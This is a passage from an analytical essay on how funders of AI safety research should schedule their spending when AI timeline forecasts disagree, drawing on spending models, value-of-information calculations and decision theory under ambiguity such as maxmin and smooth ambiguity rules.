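Several of the model's inputs are out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. They assumed that about 15% of the total was for AI risk and started the model with $4 billion. Without Bankman-Fried's money, 15% of the total is $2.3 billion, and the community's wealth would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015, rather than the roughly 20% they used as its current growth rate. In their sensitivity tests, slower growth lowers the best spending rate, but that rate stays above the growth rate.

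Timelines have also shortened. Metaculus's median for general AI was 2040 in October 2022 and has since moved to November 2030. A 2030 median was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote and is about four years away now, so their 2022–2030 averages aren't advice for someone who holds that median today. They also thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of research by outsiders. If academics or AI companies do most of the safety research, the funder's schedule hardly matters.

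A funder should recalculate the spending rates with their own inputs rather than copy them. The finding that shorter timelines call for faster spending is the most likely to hold when the inputs change.

### Why another model recommends spending less

A simpler model, in which the funder chooses a spending rate once a decade, gives the same direction but much lower rates. In this model, AI turns out friendly if enough research is finished before it arrives, and nobody knows how much is enough. If the median arrival date is about 2050, the funder should spend at most about 3% of her capital a year. If the median is a decade away, she should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. If it is a century away, she should spend nothing for 50 years.

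These rates are low mainly because the funder still values money left over after AI arrives: she wants humanity to survive, but she also wants to be rich afterwards. In Cook and Corlouer's model, leftover money is worth nothing. An earlier draft of the decade model made the same assumption and produced much higher spending, in some conditions 100% of the remaining budget. A funder who thinks philanthropy will be pointless after AI arrives, or that she will have no say over her money by then, should therefore prefer the faster schedules. In a later comment, Cook guessed that capital most likely won't be useful then and that more aggressive donating makes sense.

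The two models also differ in how quickly money becomes research. In the decade model, the funder can convert any amount into research instantly, so she loses less by waiting. Cook and Corlouer's model has diminishing returns within each year, which are a reason to start early and spread the work out.

Money may not be the scarce resource. In Cook and Corlouer's alternative model, the community has a stock of "capacity", such as skills, people and trust. It can let the capacity grow or "crunch", which means using it up on work that helps immediately but soon becomes outdated. With a median arrival year of 2040 or 2050, the community should crunch up to about 3% of its capacity a year for now, and with a 2030 median, 5–10%. Crunching should peak after the single most likely arrival year because, if capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival falls, the larger community of a later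 year can do more good despite the lower probability.

### What accurate timelines are worth

A funder can also spend money on better forecasts. The value of information is the gain in expected value from learning something before choosing. If F stands for which forecaster is right and V(a | F) is the value of project *a* on that forecast, learning F is worth

E[maxₐ V(a | F)] − maxₐ E[V(a | F)].

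The first term is the value the planner expects if she can choose after learning who is right, and the second is the value she expects if she has to choose now. In the two-forecaster example, with equal weights and constant returns, she now funds the long-term project, which has an expected value of 1.48. Learning that the slow forecaster is right wouldn't change her choice, but if she learns that the fast one is right, she switches to the near-term project and gets 1.23 instead of 0.61. The information is therefore worth half of that difference, or 0.31, which is 21% of the expected value without it. She should be willing to spend up to 17% of her money on it.

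Less reliable information is worth much less. Suppose a study names one of the forecasters as correct and is right 70% of the time. If it names the fast forecaster, the planner's credence in that forecaster rises from 50% to 70%, still below the 76% at which she would switch projects. She would fund the long-term project whatever the result, so the study is worth nothing to her. A study that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.05, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.18.

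Information is worth most to a planner who is close to switching. With a credence of 76% in the fast forecaster she is indifferent between the projects, and learning who is right is worth 0.48, or almost half of what she could expect otherwise. (Both calculations need weights on the forecasters, so a planner facing ambiguity can't value learning this way.)

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, asks how much a funder gains by adjusting her spending schedule when she changes her mind about AI timelines. The funder splits her credence between a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and Metaculus's timeline at the time, with a median of 2039. Mixing the two gives the following dates.

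| Credence in the short timeline | 25% likely by | 50% likely by | 75% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

For each change in a funder's credence, Cook uses the new credence to compare the old spending schedule with the new best one. A funder who moves from near-certainty in the medium timeline to near-certainty in the short one raises her utility by 40% by switching schedules, and one who moves the other way raises it by 20%. The worked example gives 35% instead of 40%. In the capacity version of the model, the gains are 45% and 18%.

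It isn't clear which mistake Cook considers worse. Judging by the figures, wrongly trusting the medium timeline seems worse, but he writes that people who are wrongly confident in the short one have the most to gain. Both could be true if he means absolute gains, because the chance of success is higher when there is more time. He is less confident in these results than in the original spending schedules.

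Cook finds that a funder gains little or nothing by changing the spending schedule when their credence moves by less than ten percentage points, and very little when it moves between 40% and 60%. The schedule that was best for the old credence is still close to the best for a slightly different one, and the loss from keeping it grows roughly with the square of the change. The two-forecaster example behaves the same way with square-root returns. A planner who starts with equal weights gains only 0.5% by changing her split when she moves to 60% on the fast forecaster, but 23% when she becomes certain.

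Cook's percentages are the gains to a funder who changes her mind. Timelines research is worth less than that in advance, because she doesn't know whether she will. If she is 95% confident in the medium timeline, she should expect only a 5% chance of discovering that the short one is right, so the prospect of a 40% gain in that case is worth 2% or less. Research is worth more to people whose credence could easily change a lot, such as someone who has read little and adopted a friend's forecast.

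Forecasting also takes time away from other work. If better timelines would make a researcher 20% more productive and AI is five years away, she can spend up to ten months studying them before the lost time outweighs the gain. If AI is 20 years away, she can spend more than three years. Cook has a similar model, which he calls highly flawed, and he notes the same asymmetry. People who discover they have longer than they thought can use what they learned for more years.

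### What a quiet year teaches

A planner can also learn by waiting, because each year without AI counts against the fast forecast. If *w* is her starting credence in the fast forecaster, the odds after *t* quiet years are

*w*/(1 − *w*) × e^(−0.17*t*),

where 0.17 is the difference between the two hazard rates. The odds halve about every four years. Her own hazard rate, the average of the two forecasters' rates weighted by her current credences, falls as follows.

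| Years without AI | Credence in fast forecaster | Hazard rate (per year) | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.115 | 7.8 years |
| 4 | 34% | 0.087 | 11.7 years |
| 8 | 20% | 0.065 | 16 years |
| 20 | 3% | 0.035 | 22 years |

Her median date therefore moves more than a year later for every year that passes without the predicted event. She is only applying Bayes's rule to forecasts she wrote down at the start, though a critic might accuse her of postponing the prediction whenever it fails.

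This learning doesn't help her choose between the projects, because she already prefers the long-term project and quiet years only strengthen that preference. If she starts it four years from now, it will mature in year 12 instead of year 8, and its expected value today falls from 1.48 to 1.18.

A planner who starts with 90% on the fast forecaster would learn something useful. She would first fund the near-term project, then switch after about six quiet years, when her credence fell below 76%. But by then she would have lost six years on a project that takes eight to mature.

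She might do better to wait for a study than for the passage of time. Suppose that she can start either project later with the same lags and values, and that the study will certainly show who is right. With equal starting weights, waiting is worthwhile only if the study takes less than about 2.4 years. If it takes longer, she loses more from the chance that AI arrives first than she gains from choosing correctly.

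But she rarely has to stop work to learn more. Benchmark results, company revenue figures and investigations like METR's come out whether or not she has funded anything. They can also support the fast forecaster's view, which quiet years can't do. She can start the long-term project now and redirect later grants if the evidence is strong enough.

### When waiting keeps options open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a general argument for delaying irreversible decisions, and Claude Henry independently published a similar one. A standard case is a plan to flood a valley for a dam. Suppose the dam is equally likely to bring a gain of 4 or a loss of 2. Its expected value is 1, so a planner who has to choose now should build it. But if she will learn the outcome next year, she can wait and build only if it is a gain. Waiting is worth half of 4, or 2, minus the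 cost of a year's delay. The extra 1, before that cost, is the option value of leaving the valley dry.

The argument works because the planner can still flood the valley next year if she waits, but can't restore it if she floods it this year. The chance to learn more is therefore a reason to favour the choice that leaves more options open, even if she isn't averse to risk.

Saving money seems to keep options open, as leaving the valley dry does, because the funder can spend savings later but can't recover a grant. This is the best argument for patience, and it is stronger when the savings grow. Forethought likewise says the advantages of longer timelines include more time to build up resources and improve strategic understanding.

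For AI safety, though, not spending is irreversible too. Each year of delay in starting a research field removes the chance of having it ready by a certain date, and if AI arrives during the delay, every remaining option disappears. In the two-forecaster example, a one-year delay reduces the long-term project's value by 6%, even though the planner still has all her money.

The planner can build the safeguards in a year, so she may be able to postpone them until AI looks close, but she can't wait that long to start a field that takes eight years to mature. Option value is therefore a reason to start the slow work first and hold back some money for the fast work. This goes against Delaney's preference for preparing for an early arrival first. The argument depends largely on whether the planner will recognise that AI is close while there is still time to build the safeguards.

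Some spending gives a funder more options later. If she trains researchers who understand several kinds of AI system, those researchers can move to whichever problem becomes urgent. If she saves the money instead, there may be no trained researchers to fund when she decides to act.

### Whether there will be a warning

Cook and Corlouer call a warning that AI is about to arrive a "fire alarm". Their main schedules assume there won't be one, but they also test two cases with one. If the funder can spend 10% of her money in the last six months, U rises by 36%. If she can spend 20% in the last year, it rises by 56%. The prospect of a warning also raises the best spending rate before the warning comes, which Cook and Corlouer found surprising. Perhaps this is because it acts like extra money, which also raises the best rate in the model by bringing the steep part of the S-curve within reach.

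The size of these gains is doubtful. Cook later acknowledged that the economist Phil Trammell had found a problem with how the model handles the warning, and said he hadn't calculated corrected results. The model uses different exponents for spending before and during the warning, so its results depend on the units used for money, which should make no difference. Switching from millions of dollars to dollars multiplies the apparent research from normal spending by 63, but only doubles it for spending during the warning. The Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem because it uses the same exponents in both periods.

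Cook and Corlouer's assumptions about the warning are otherwise fairly modest. They estimate that it would last six months by imagining that the leading company has built AGI but is holding it back for safety reasons, and guessing how far behind a less careful rival would be. Their 90% interval runs from one month to two years. They doubt that funders could spend more than about a tenth of their money in six months, because transactions take time and people might fear a false alarm. They also expect research money to achieve little by then, because the most useful work may have to happen inside a secured laboratory. But everyone would have a clearer idea of what the AI looked like, and politicians and developers might be more willing to listen.

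Developers could create such a period deliberately. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to develop and deploy superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. In many of the cases he models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause would give funders a last chance to spend, though the paper is not about when they should do so.

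Ord is much more pessimistic about learning in time to plan. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to be resolved until only "knee-jerk" responses are possible. Waiting for certainty therefore means choosing one of the bluntest and least effective options.

Ord disagrees with Cook and Corlouer mainly about how useful the last months before AI arrives would be. Ord doesn't deny that people may know AI is close six months ahead, and Cook and Corlouer don't claim that a funder could do most of her work in those months. The two-forecaster example shows what a funder would have to believe to save all her money for the last months. Ignoring interest, suppose she keeps her whole unit of money and builds the near-term safeguards when the warning comes. If the warning always came at least a year ahead, this plan would be worth 2 whenever AI took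 more than a year to arrive. Its expected value would be 1.79, compared with 1.48 for the long-term project now. If the warning might not come, she needs to be at least 83% sure that it will for saving to be the better choice.

Even that overstates the value of waiting. The safeguards take a year to build, so a six-month warning would be useless for this project. If she could spend only a tenth of her savings in time, waiting would be worth 0.18 even if a warning were guaranteed, about an eighth of the value of acting now.

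The warning may not be obvious either, given how differently forecasters reacted to METR's November report. Some funders may take the report as that warning, and others as one more data point. A funder who keeps a reserve for the last months should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make her spend it, and make arrangements beforehand with the people she would pay.

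## Disagreement as ambiguity: several distributions without agreed weights

A planner needs weights to pool two forecasts, but she may think she has no good basis for choosing them, since Epoch AI's own staff weighted the same models so differently. If she keeps both forecasts without weighting them, she faces ambiguity and needs a way to choose between projects that doesn't start from a single distribution.

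### Why a shared payoff can matter

Besides the two urns, Ellsberg described a single urn with balls of three colours. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. A player compares four bets, each paying $10 if it wins.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst-case expected value |
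|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | $6.67 |

Many people prefer betting on black to betting on red, but also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", choosing the bet whose chances they know both times. This violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility. According to the principle, a payoff that two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets only adds a $10 prize for yellow to each bet in the first pair, so someone who prefers black in the first pair should prefer "black or yellow" in the second.

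Yellow matters to these players as a hedge. The fewer red balls there are, the more yellow ones there must be, so "red or yellow" wins two-thirds of the time whatever the ratio. A planner can hedge the same way if she has two projects and one does well when the other does badly.

### The maxmin rule

The best-known rule for choosing under ambiguity comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989. A planner who follows it works out each option's expected value under the distribution least favourable to that option, and picks the option for which this figure is highest. For option *a*, the figure is

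V(*a*) = min E_P[L_a(T)], over all P in C.

Here C is the set of distributions she takes seriously, and L_a(T) is the option's leverage if AI arrives at date T. The last column of the urn table shows that the rule gives the usual choices in both pairs.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, including one they call uncertainty aversion, which says that a person who is indifferent between two options likes any mixture of them at least as much as either. *Randomize at your own Risk* gives a simple reason why mixing helps. If a person tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on an ambiguous event or against it, her chance of winning is one half whether or not the event happens.

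In the two-forecaster example, let *y* be the share of the money that goes to the long-term project. The portfolio is worth 1.23 − 0.63*y* on the fast forecast and 0.37 + 1.99*y* on the slow one. The near-term project alone could be worth as little as 0.37, and the long-term project alone as little as 0.61. If the planner gives 33% to the long-term project, both forecasters predict 1.03. Giving it more would lower the fast forecaster's figure, and giving it less would lower the slow forecaster's, so 33% is the maxmin choice.

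The answer is the same if she adds every weighted average of the two forecasts to C, because an average is never worse than the worse of the two.

With equal weights, this protection lowers her expected value by 31%, from the 1.48 she would get by funding only the long-term project to 1.03 with the 33% split. The split maximises expected value only if she gives 76% weight to the fast forecaster and 24% to the slow one. At those weights the two projects are equally good, so any other split would do just as well. Although the maxmin planner declined to choose weights, she acts as if she had chosen the pair for which her highest achievable expected value is lowest.

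With diminishing returns, it is harder to tell from the grants alone whether a planner trusts neither forecaster or is sure that AI is coming soon. If each project's payoff scales with the square root of its funding, the maxmin planner gives the long-term project 20% of the funding, and the fast forecaster would give it 19% on her own forecast. A planner who weights the forecasters equally would give it 77%.

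### The smooth model

Maxmin takes no account of anything but the worst case. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a less drastic rule:

V(*a*) = Σ μᵢ × φ(Eᵢ[L_a(T)]).

Eᵢ is an option's expected value under forecaster *i*'s distribution, μᵢ is the weight the planner puts on that forecaster, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the rule is equivalent to averaging the forecasters' probabilities using those weights. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as values rise, the planner dislikes options whose expected value varies between forecasters. The more sharply φ bends, the closer she comes to maxmin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

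If the planner uses equal weights and a logarithmic penalty, φ(x) = ln x, the best share for the long-term project is 89%. Moving from 100% to 89% raises the portfolio's value by 11% on the fast forecast and lowers it by 9% on the slow one. With a logarithmic penalty she cares about proportional changes, so the move is just worth making. A stronger penalty, φ(x) = −1/x, brings the best share most of the way to the maxmin share.

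| Rule | Share for long-term project | Value on fast forecast | Value on slow forecast | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | 100% | 0.61 | 2.36 | 1.48 |
| Smooth, φ = ln x | 89% | 0.67 | 2.14 | 1.41 |
| Smooth, φ = −1/x | 59% | 0.86 | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| Maxmin | 33% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The logarithmic planner gives up only 5% of the equal-weight average, which seems reasonable if she distrusts her weights. But the model still requires weights, so it is poorly suited to a planner who has none.

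The exact weights matter less with the logarithmic penalty. The planner lowers the long-term project's share steadily, from 100% at a credence of 45% in the fast forecaster to zero at 91%, instead of switching all her money at 76%.

### Which forecast is the worst case

The least favourable forecast depends on the project. The slow forecast is worse for the near-term project, because the safeguards would probably be obsolete before AI arrived, and the fast forecast is worse for the long-term project, because the field probably wouldn't have matured in time. So although more ambiguity aversion means more money for the near-term project in the table, it doesn't follow that cautious planners should generally prepare for short timelines.

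Ambiguity aversion shifts the equal-weight planner towards the near-term project only because she started with everything in the long-term one. A planner who puts 90% of the weight on the fast forecaster starts with everything in the near-term project, so ambiguity aversion shifts her towards the long-term one. She gives the long-term project 3% with the logarithmic penalty, 15% with the stronger penalty and 33% under maxmin.

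Ambiguity aversion amounts to giving extra weight to short timelines if every available project takes years to have an effect. The fast forecast is then the worst case for all of them, so a maxmin planner acts as if that forecast were correct.

These figures count only what the projects add. Suppose the planner instead applies maxmin to how well the future goes as a whole. If she thinks the future would be worse on the fast forecast by 0.87 or more before she spends anything, that forecast is the worst case for every split, and she funds only the near-term project. If she thinks it would be worse on the slow forecast by 1.75 or more, she funds only the long-term one. A foundation's grants add little compared with the value of the whole future, so even a small proportional difference between the forecasts could be enough to put all her money into one project.

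An expected-value planner can ignore all this, because the value of the future without her money adds the same amount to every option. A maxmin planner has to decide which timeline is worse overall, which is hard to do from Forethought's estimates. They put takeover risk higher if AI arrives soon, but Taylor gives a future without a takeover a lower value if AI research is automated in 2045 rather than 2027.

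### If the research might not work

So far the forecasters have agreed on what each project achieves if AI arrives in the right period. But nobody knows how much safety research reduces the danger, and the planner may have no agreed probabilities for that either.

Let *e* be the fraction of its assumed value that a project delivers, and let *c* be its cost in the same units. The worst case for a project is now the lowest credible *e* multiplied by the lowest expected value, minus *c*. If the planner can't rule out *e* = 0, the worst case is −*c*. Funding nothing is worth zero, so under maxmin she rejects every project that costs anything, however promising it is.

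The smooth model handles this better, but it can't use a logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Klibanoff and colleagues also derive an exponential form, whose simplest version is φ(x) = −e^(−x). If the planner gives a 10% chance that neither project does any good and divides the rest equally between the two forecasts, she would value her preferred split between the projects at 0.97. An expected-value planner would value the long-term project at 1.33, and a maxmin planner would value either project at zero.

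Under maxmin, milder doubts about a project can increase its share. Suppose the planner trusts the near-term project but thinks the long-term one might deliver only half of its value. She raises the long-term project's share from 33% to 50%, because she is using it to protect herself against the slow forecast and now needs more of it for the same protection. The share keeps rising, to 76%, as the lowest value she considers credible falls to 16% of the project's full value. Below that, the long-term project is worth less than the near-term one even on the slow forecast, and its share drops to zero. An equal-weight expected-value planner who assumed that the long-term project delivers half its value would switch to the near-term one.

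### Caution can mean more prevention or less

In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013) use the smooth model to compare self-insurance, which reduces the loss from a bad outcome, with self-protection, which makes the outcome less likely. They find that ambiguity aversion increases self-insurance but may reduce self-protection. Ambiguity about a catastrophe is therefore not always a reason to spend more on preventing it, although people often treat it as one.

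An ambiguity-averse person acts as if the bad outcome were more likely than her average estimate. That makes self-insurance more attractive, because it helps when the bad outcome happens. For self-protection, Alary and colleagues consider an effort that lowers the probability of a loss by the same amount whichever scenario is right. Pessimism doesn't increase the benefit of this effort, but it makes the cost matter more to her, because she thinks she is more likely to suffer the loss and miss the money she spent.

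The result depends on how effort changes the probabilities and when people make it. As Alary and colleagues explain, a 2011 paper by Snow reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that effort lowers every possible probability by the same proportion, so that it does the most good in the worst scenario. In *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, Berger found that if people make the effort one period before the uncertainty resolves, ambiguity aversion raises self-protection in the usual case where effort doesn't add to the ambiguity.

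In the simpler cases, ambiguity aversion increases an effort if the effort does more good in the scenarios that are worse to begin with, and reduces it if the effort does less good in them. For AI safety, the direction can depend on how bad the scenarios are. The example is again the project that lowers the log-odds of an AI takeover by 0.1, but now the planner gives equal weight to two possible levels of risk. The last column applies the logarithmic penalty to the chance of avoiding a takeover.

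| Possible levels of takeover risk | Risk removed at each level (points) | Average | Worth to an ambiguity-averse planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 50% | 0.9 or 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 50% or 90% | 2.5 or 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

In the second row, the planner acts as if the 90% scenario had a five-in-six chance of being right. The project does the least good in that scenario, so she values the project at about 30% less than an expected-value planner would.

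### Lashkari's question

In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, considers ambiguity aversion as an alternative to expected utility in Charles Jones's model of safety spending. (The slides carry a date in July 2023, which must be a mistake, because they discuss a paper from 2025.) Under the heading "Risk vs. Uncertainty", one slide asks "Ambiguity aversion?" and gives a maxmin objective:

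max over *a*, min over π in Π, of π(*a*) × u_EC(*a*) + (1 − π(*a*)) × u_N(*a*).

Here *a* is the action society takes, π is the probability of an existential catastrophe, and the two *u* terms are the utilities with and without one. Π is the set of probabilities that society takes seriously. Lashkari doesn't say which probabilities should be in Π, and doesn't solve for the best level of spending. The ambiguity is about the chance of catastrophe, not about when AI will arrive.

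Another slide gives reasons not to settle for a single probability. It presents a survey of 2,778 AI experts as the leading source of such estimates, and lists framing, overconfidence and the availability heuristic (judging events by how easily they come to mind) among the biases that might affect the answers.

The amount society should spend under this objective would depend heavily on Π. If Π contained several levels of risk, and spending lowered all of them by the same proportion, the highest level would always be the worst case. Society would then spend more than it would if it used an average estimate, other things being equal. But if spending couldn't reduce the highest level, society should spend nothing.

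### The case for ambiguity aversion

The best argument for ambiguity aversion is that a made-up probability isn't as good a guide as a known one. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets different answers. She may guess that one of them has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but she knows much less about that 20% than about a 20% chance in a lottery, so she wants to be more careful with it. A planner who puts 50% on each of two AI timeline forecasters because she can't tell which is better informed is in much the same position.

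A stricter view is that she should rely only on comparisons that hold under every distribution in her set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under each distribution, and "subjectively rational" if it follows maxmin.

The stricter standard can't rank the near-term project against the long-term one, since each is better on one forecast, but it can still rule out some options. Suppose a third project is worth 0.9 on both forecasts. Neither original project beats it on both, but the 33% split does, with a value of 1.03. The planner can therefore reject the third project without weighting the forecasters.

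Board members who believe different forecasts will also agree on the value of the split, but they won't agree that it is the best choice. A member who believes the slow forecast expects 2.36 from the long-term project, so she will think the split achieves less than half of what the money could.

### Changing plans and refusing information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) is that choices which look sensible in a single decision lead to absurd behaviour when someone decides in stages. In the three-colour urn, suppose she prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", and then learns that the ball is not yellow. She now has to choose between red and black. The chance of black is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. Under maxmin she switches to black, although she knew from the start that yellow would pay the same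 on either bet.

The same thing can happen with the two forecasters. Suppose someone else pays for the first year of both projects, and the planner can wait until the end of that year to settle the split without reducing the value of either project. If AI arrives during the year, neither project produces any value, so any plan she makes now matters only if AI doesn't arrive by then. Under maxmin, she plans to give the long-term project 33%.

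AI does not arrive during the year, so she updates both forecasts. The chance that it arrives between years 1 and 8 is now 75% on the fast forecast and 19% on the slow one. With these figures, she would have to give the long-term project 40% to get the best worst-case outcome, so she abandons her plan.

Her plan had already allowed for everything she has learned. At the start, the fast forecaster's 18% chance of arrival within a year lowered the expected value of both projects, while the slow forecaster's 3% chance barely lowered it. Once the year is over, the planned split is worth 1.25 on the fast forecast but only 1.06 on the slow one. The slow forecast is now the worst case, so she moves money to protect against it. An expected-value planner with equal starting weights would have planned to fund only the long-term project, and would keep to that plan.

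The 40% split guarantees only 0.98 when judged from the start, compared with 1.03 for the original plan. If the planner foresees that she will change her mind, she should be willing to give up as much as 0.04 to fix the split now and avoid free information about whether AI arrives in the first year. The smooth model has the same problem. If the planner with the logarithmic penalty updates both her weights and the forecasts by Bayes's rule, the long-term project's share rises from 89% to 98% after the quiet year.

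The maxmin planner also can't learn which forecaster to trust, which is an even more serious problem. After 20 years without AI, a planner who began with equal weights would give the fast forecaster a weight of only 3%. The maxmin planner would still treat the two forecasts exactly as she did at the start, because neither has become impossible. If she were offered the same two projects again, with the years counted from then, she would again choose 33%. She could drop forecasts that have done badly, but she would have to choose a cutoff, which is much like choosing weights.

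Al-Najjar and Weinstein also describe a player who lets a sunk cost affect her bets. Before the draw, she can pay a fee to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, she then bets on red or black. If the fee is $3, the best plan under maxmin is to pay it and bet on red, which is worth at least $3.67. If the fee is above $3.33, the best plan is to bet on black without paying it. So if she sticks to her plans, her choice between red and black depends on whether she paid the fee, even though the fee doesn't change what either bet pays.

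### How the set is drawn

Maxmin also depends heavily on which distributions the planner allows. Suppose she thinks the fast forecaster deserves between 25% and 75% of the weight. Even at 75%, the long-term project is slightly better, so she gives it all the money. If she raises the upper limit to 80%, she gives it 33%, so a five-point change in the least certain number in the problem moves two-thirds of the money.

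A single extreme forecaster can matter as much. If the planner includes someone who believes the hazard rate is 0.5 a year, with a median of about 17 months, the maxmin share for the long-term project falls from 33% to 26%, however few people agree with her. If she is instead certain that AI will arrive within a year, every project is worthless in the worst case, and the planner can no longer use the rule to choose between them.

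Klibanoff and colleagues make the related criticism that when a maxmin planner has a wide set of distributions, an observer can't tell whether she knows less than other people or is just more cautious. The smooth model is meant to separate the two by putting her beliefs in the weights and her caution in φ. But Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, uses an Ellsberg-style thought experiment to question whether it succeeds.

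Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that the caution needs a special theory. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet often knows more about it than the person who takes it, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds. People may carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. On this view, a funder has good reason to be wary of a forecast from a company that gains from optimism about AI, but she should deal with that by thinking about the company's incentives, because nobody is choosing the arrival date to hurt her.

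### Replies to the objections

In *Two out of three ain’t bad*, Siniscalchi accepts that these patterns follow from ambiguity aversion but denies that they are irrational. He argues that no theory can at once allow every attitude to ambiguity, have people follow through on their plans, and make their choices depend only on what can still happen, so everyone has to compromise on at least one of these goals. He sees no neutral standard by which others can call a planner irrational if she has thought carefully about her preferences and still isn't embarrassed by them.

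He also thinks it is misleading to accuse an ambiguity-averse person of refusing information. Information still has positive value to her, but she may value commitment more. The two-forecaster example supports him. A free study certain to identify the right forecaster would raise the maxmin planner's guaranteed value from 1.03 to 1.23, so she would accept it. She turns down only news that would tempt her to change a good plan without helping her improve it.

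This is a decent defence of refusing information, but it is weaker for a planner who can't learn. Suppose the study identifies the right forecaster 70% of the time. If the planner could commit to a plan in advance, she would give the long-term project nothing when the study points to the fast forecaster and 55% when it points to the slow one, which guarantees 1.13. But both forecasts are still in her set after she sees the result, so she goes back to giving the project 33%, and the study is useful to her only if somebody holds her to the plan.

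*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* replies that many of the key objections don't apply to quite a few newer models, and that Ellsberg's examples aren't the best way to see why reasonable people act on ambiguity. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that their opponents have found a real gap in Bayesian methods, which tell a planner how to update her beliefs but not what makes those beliefs reasonable.

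The planner can also avoid the reversals, but each way of doing so has a drawback. She could stick to 33% because that was her plan, even though the reason for it no longer applies. In Hanany and Klibanoff's version of this, people discard whichever distributions would make them change course. Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss this version and find it hard to see why a rational person would choose which evidence to believe based on her plans.

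Another remedy, from Epstein and Schneider, is to enlarge the set of forecasts at the start. The planner adds forecasts that combine one forecaster's chance of arrival in the first year with the other's chances afterwards. Whatever she does, the worst case now uses the fast forecaster's chance of arrival in the first year, so she chooses 40% immediately and keeps to it. This makes her plans consistent but lowers her guaranteed value to 0.98. If she can revise the split every year, she has to include every forecast that switches between the two hazard rates from one year to the next, although neither forecaster believes any of them.

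## Disagreement as model uncertainty: several models, perhaps all wrong

Pooling and maxmin both assume that the planner's list of forecasts is adequate. Yet both forecasters in the numerical example assume a constant hazard rate, which real forecasters rarely do, and any model may be wrong in ways nobody has thought of. A planner who worries about this has to prepare for arrival dates that are unlikely under every model on her list.

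*Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) separates three layers of uncertainty: chance within a model, doubt about which model is right, and misspecification, the worry that all the models are wrong. Aydogan and colleagues tested the same three layers. In the two-forecaster example, both models would be wrong if, say, a bottleneck held AI back for 15 years and then disappeared.

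More data may not settle the matter. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* defines a planner who fears misspecification as one who allows that no evidence she could feasibly collect would show that any of her models is adequate.

### Averaging the models

Bayesian model averaging deals with doubt among models. The planner gives each model a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the evidence so far, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Her forecast is then

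f(t) = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ(t), where wᵢ ∝ (starting weight of model i) × P(evidence | model i).

If she has no evidence yet, or the evidence fits every model equally well, this is the same as averaging the forecasters' probabilities with her starting weights, so the projects are still worth 0.80 and 1.48. The method adds a rule for changing the weights. She already used that rule when she moved credence from the fast forecaster to the slow one after each quiet year.

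The rule works well if one of the models is right. If none is, the weight moves to whichever fits the past best, and that model may be a poor guide to the future. Suppose the true hazard rate is 0.01 a year for 15 years, because of the bottleneck, and 0.5 a year afterwards. The first 15 years will probably pass without an arrival, and if they do, the planner's credence in the fast forecaster will fall from 50% to 7%. Although she has applied Bayes's rule correctly, she will then put the chance of arrival in the following year at 4%, when it is really 39%.

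### Robust control

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method from control theory for decision makers who have a model but don't fully trust it. The planner starts with a reference distribution *q*, such as her pooled forecast. She then considers every other distribution *p*, and charges each one a penalty for its distance from *q*:

V(*a*) = min over *p* of { E_p[L_a(T)] + λ × R(*p*‖*q*) }.

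R is the relative entropy, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as *p* moves away from *q*. The penalty parameter λ measures her trust in the reference, *q*. If λ is very large, she uses ordinary expected value under *q*. If it is small, distributions far from *q* carry only a small penalty, so she takes very unfavourable ones seriously.

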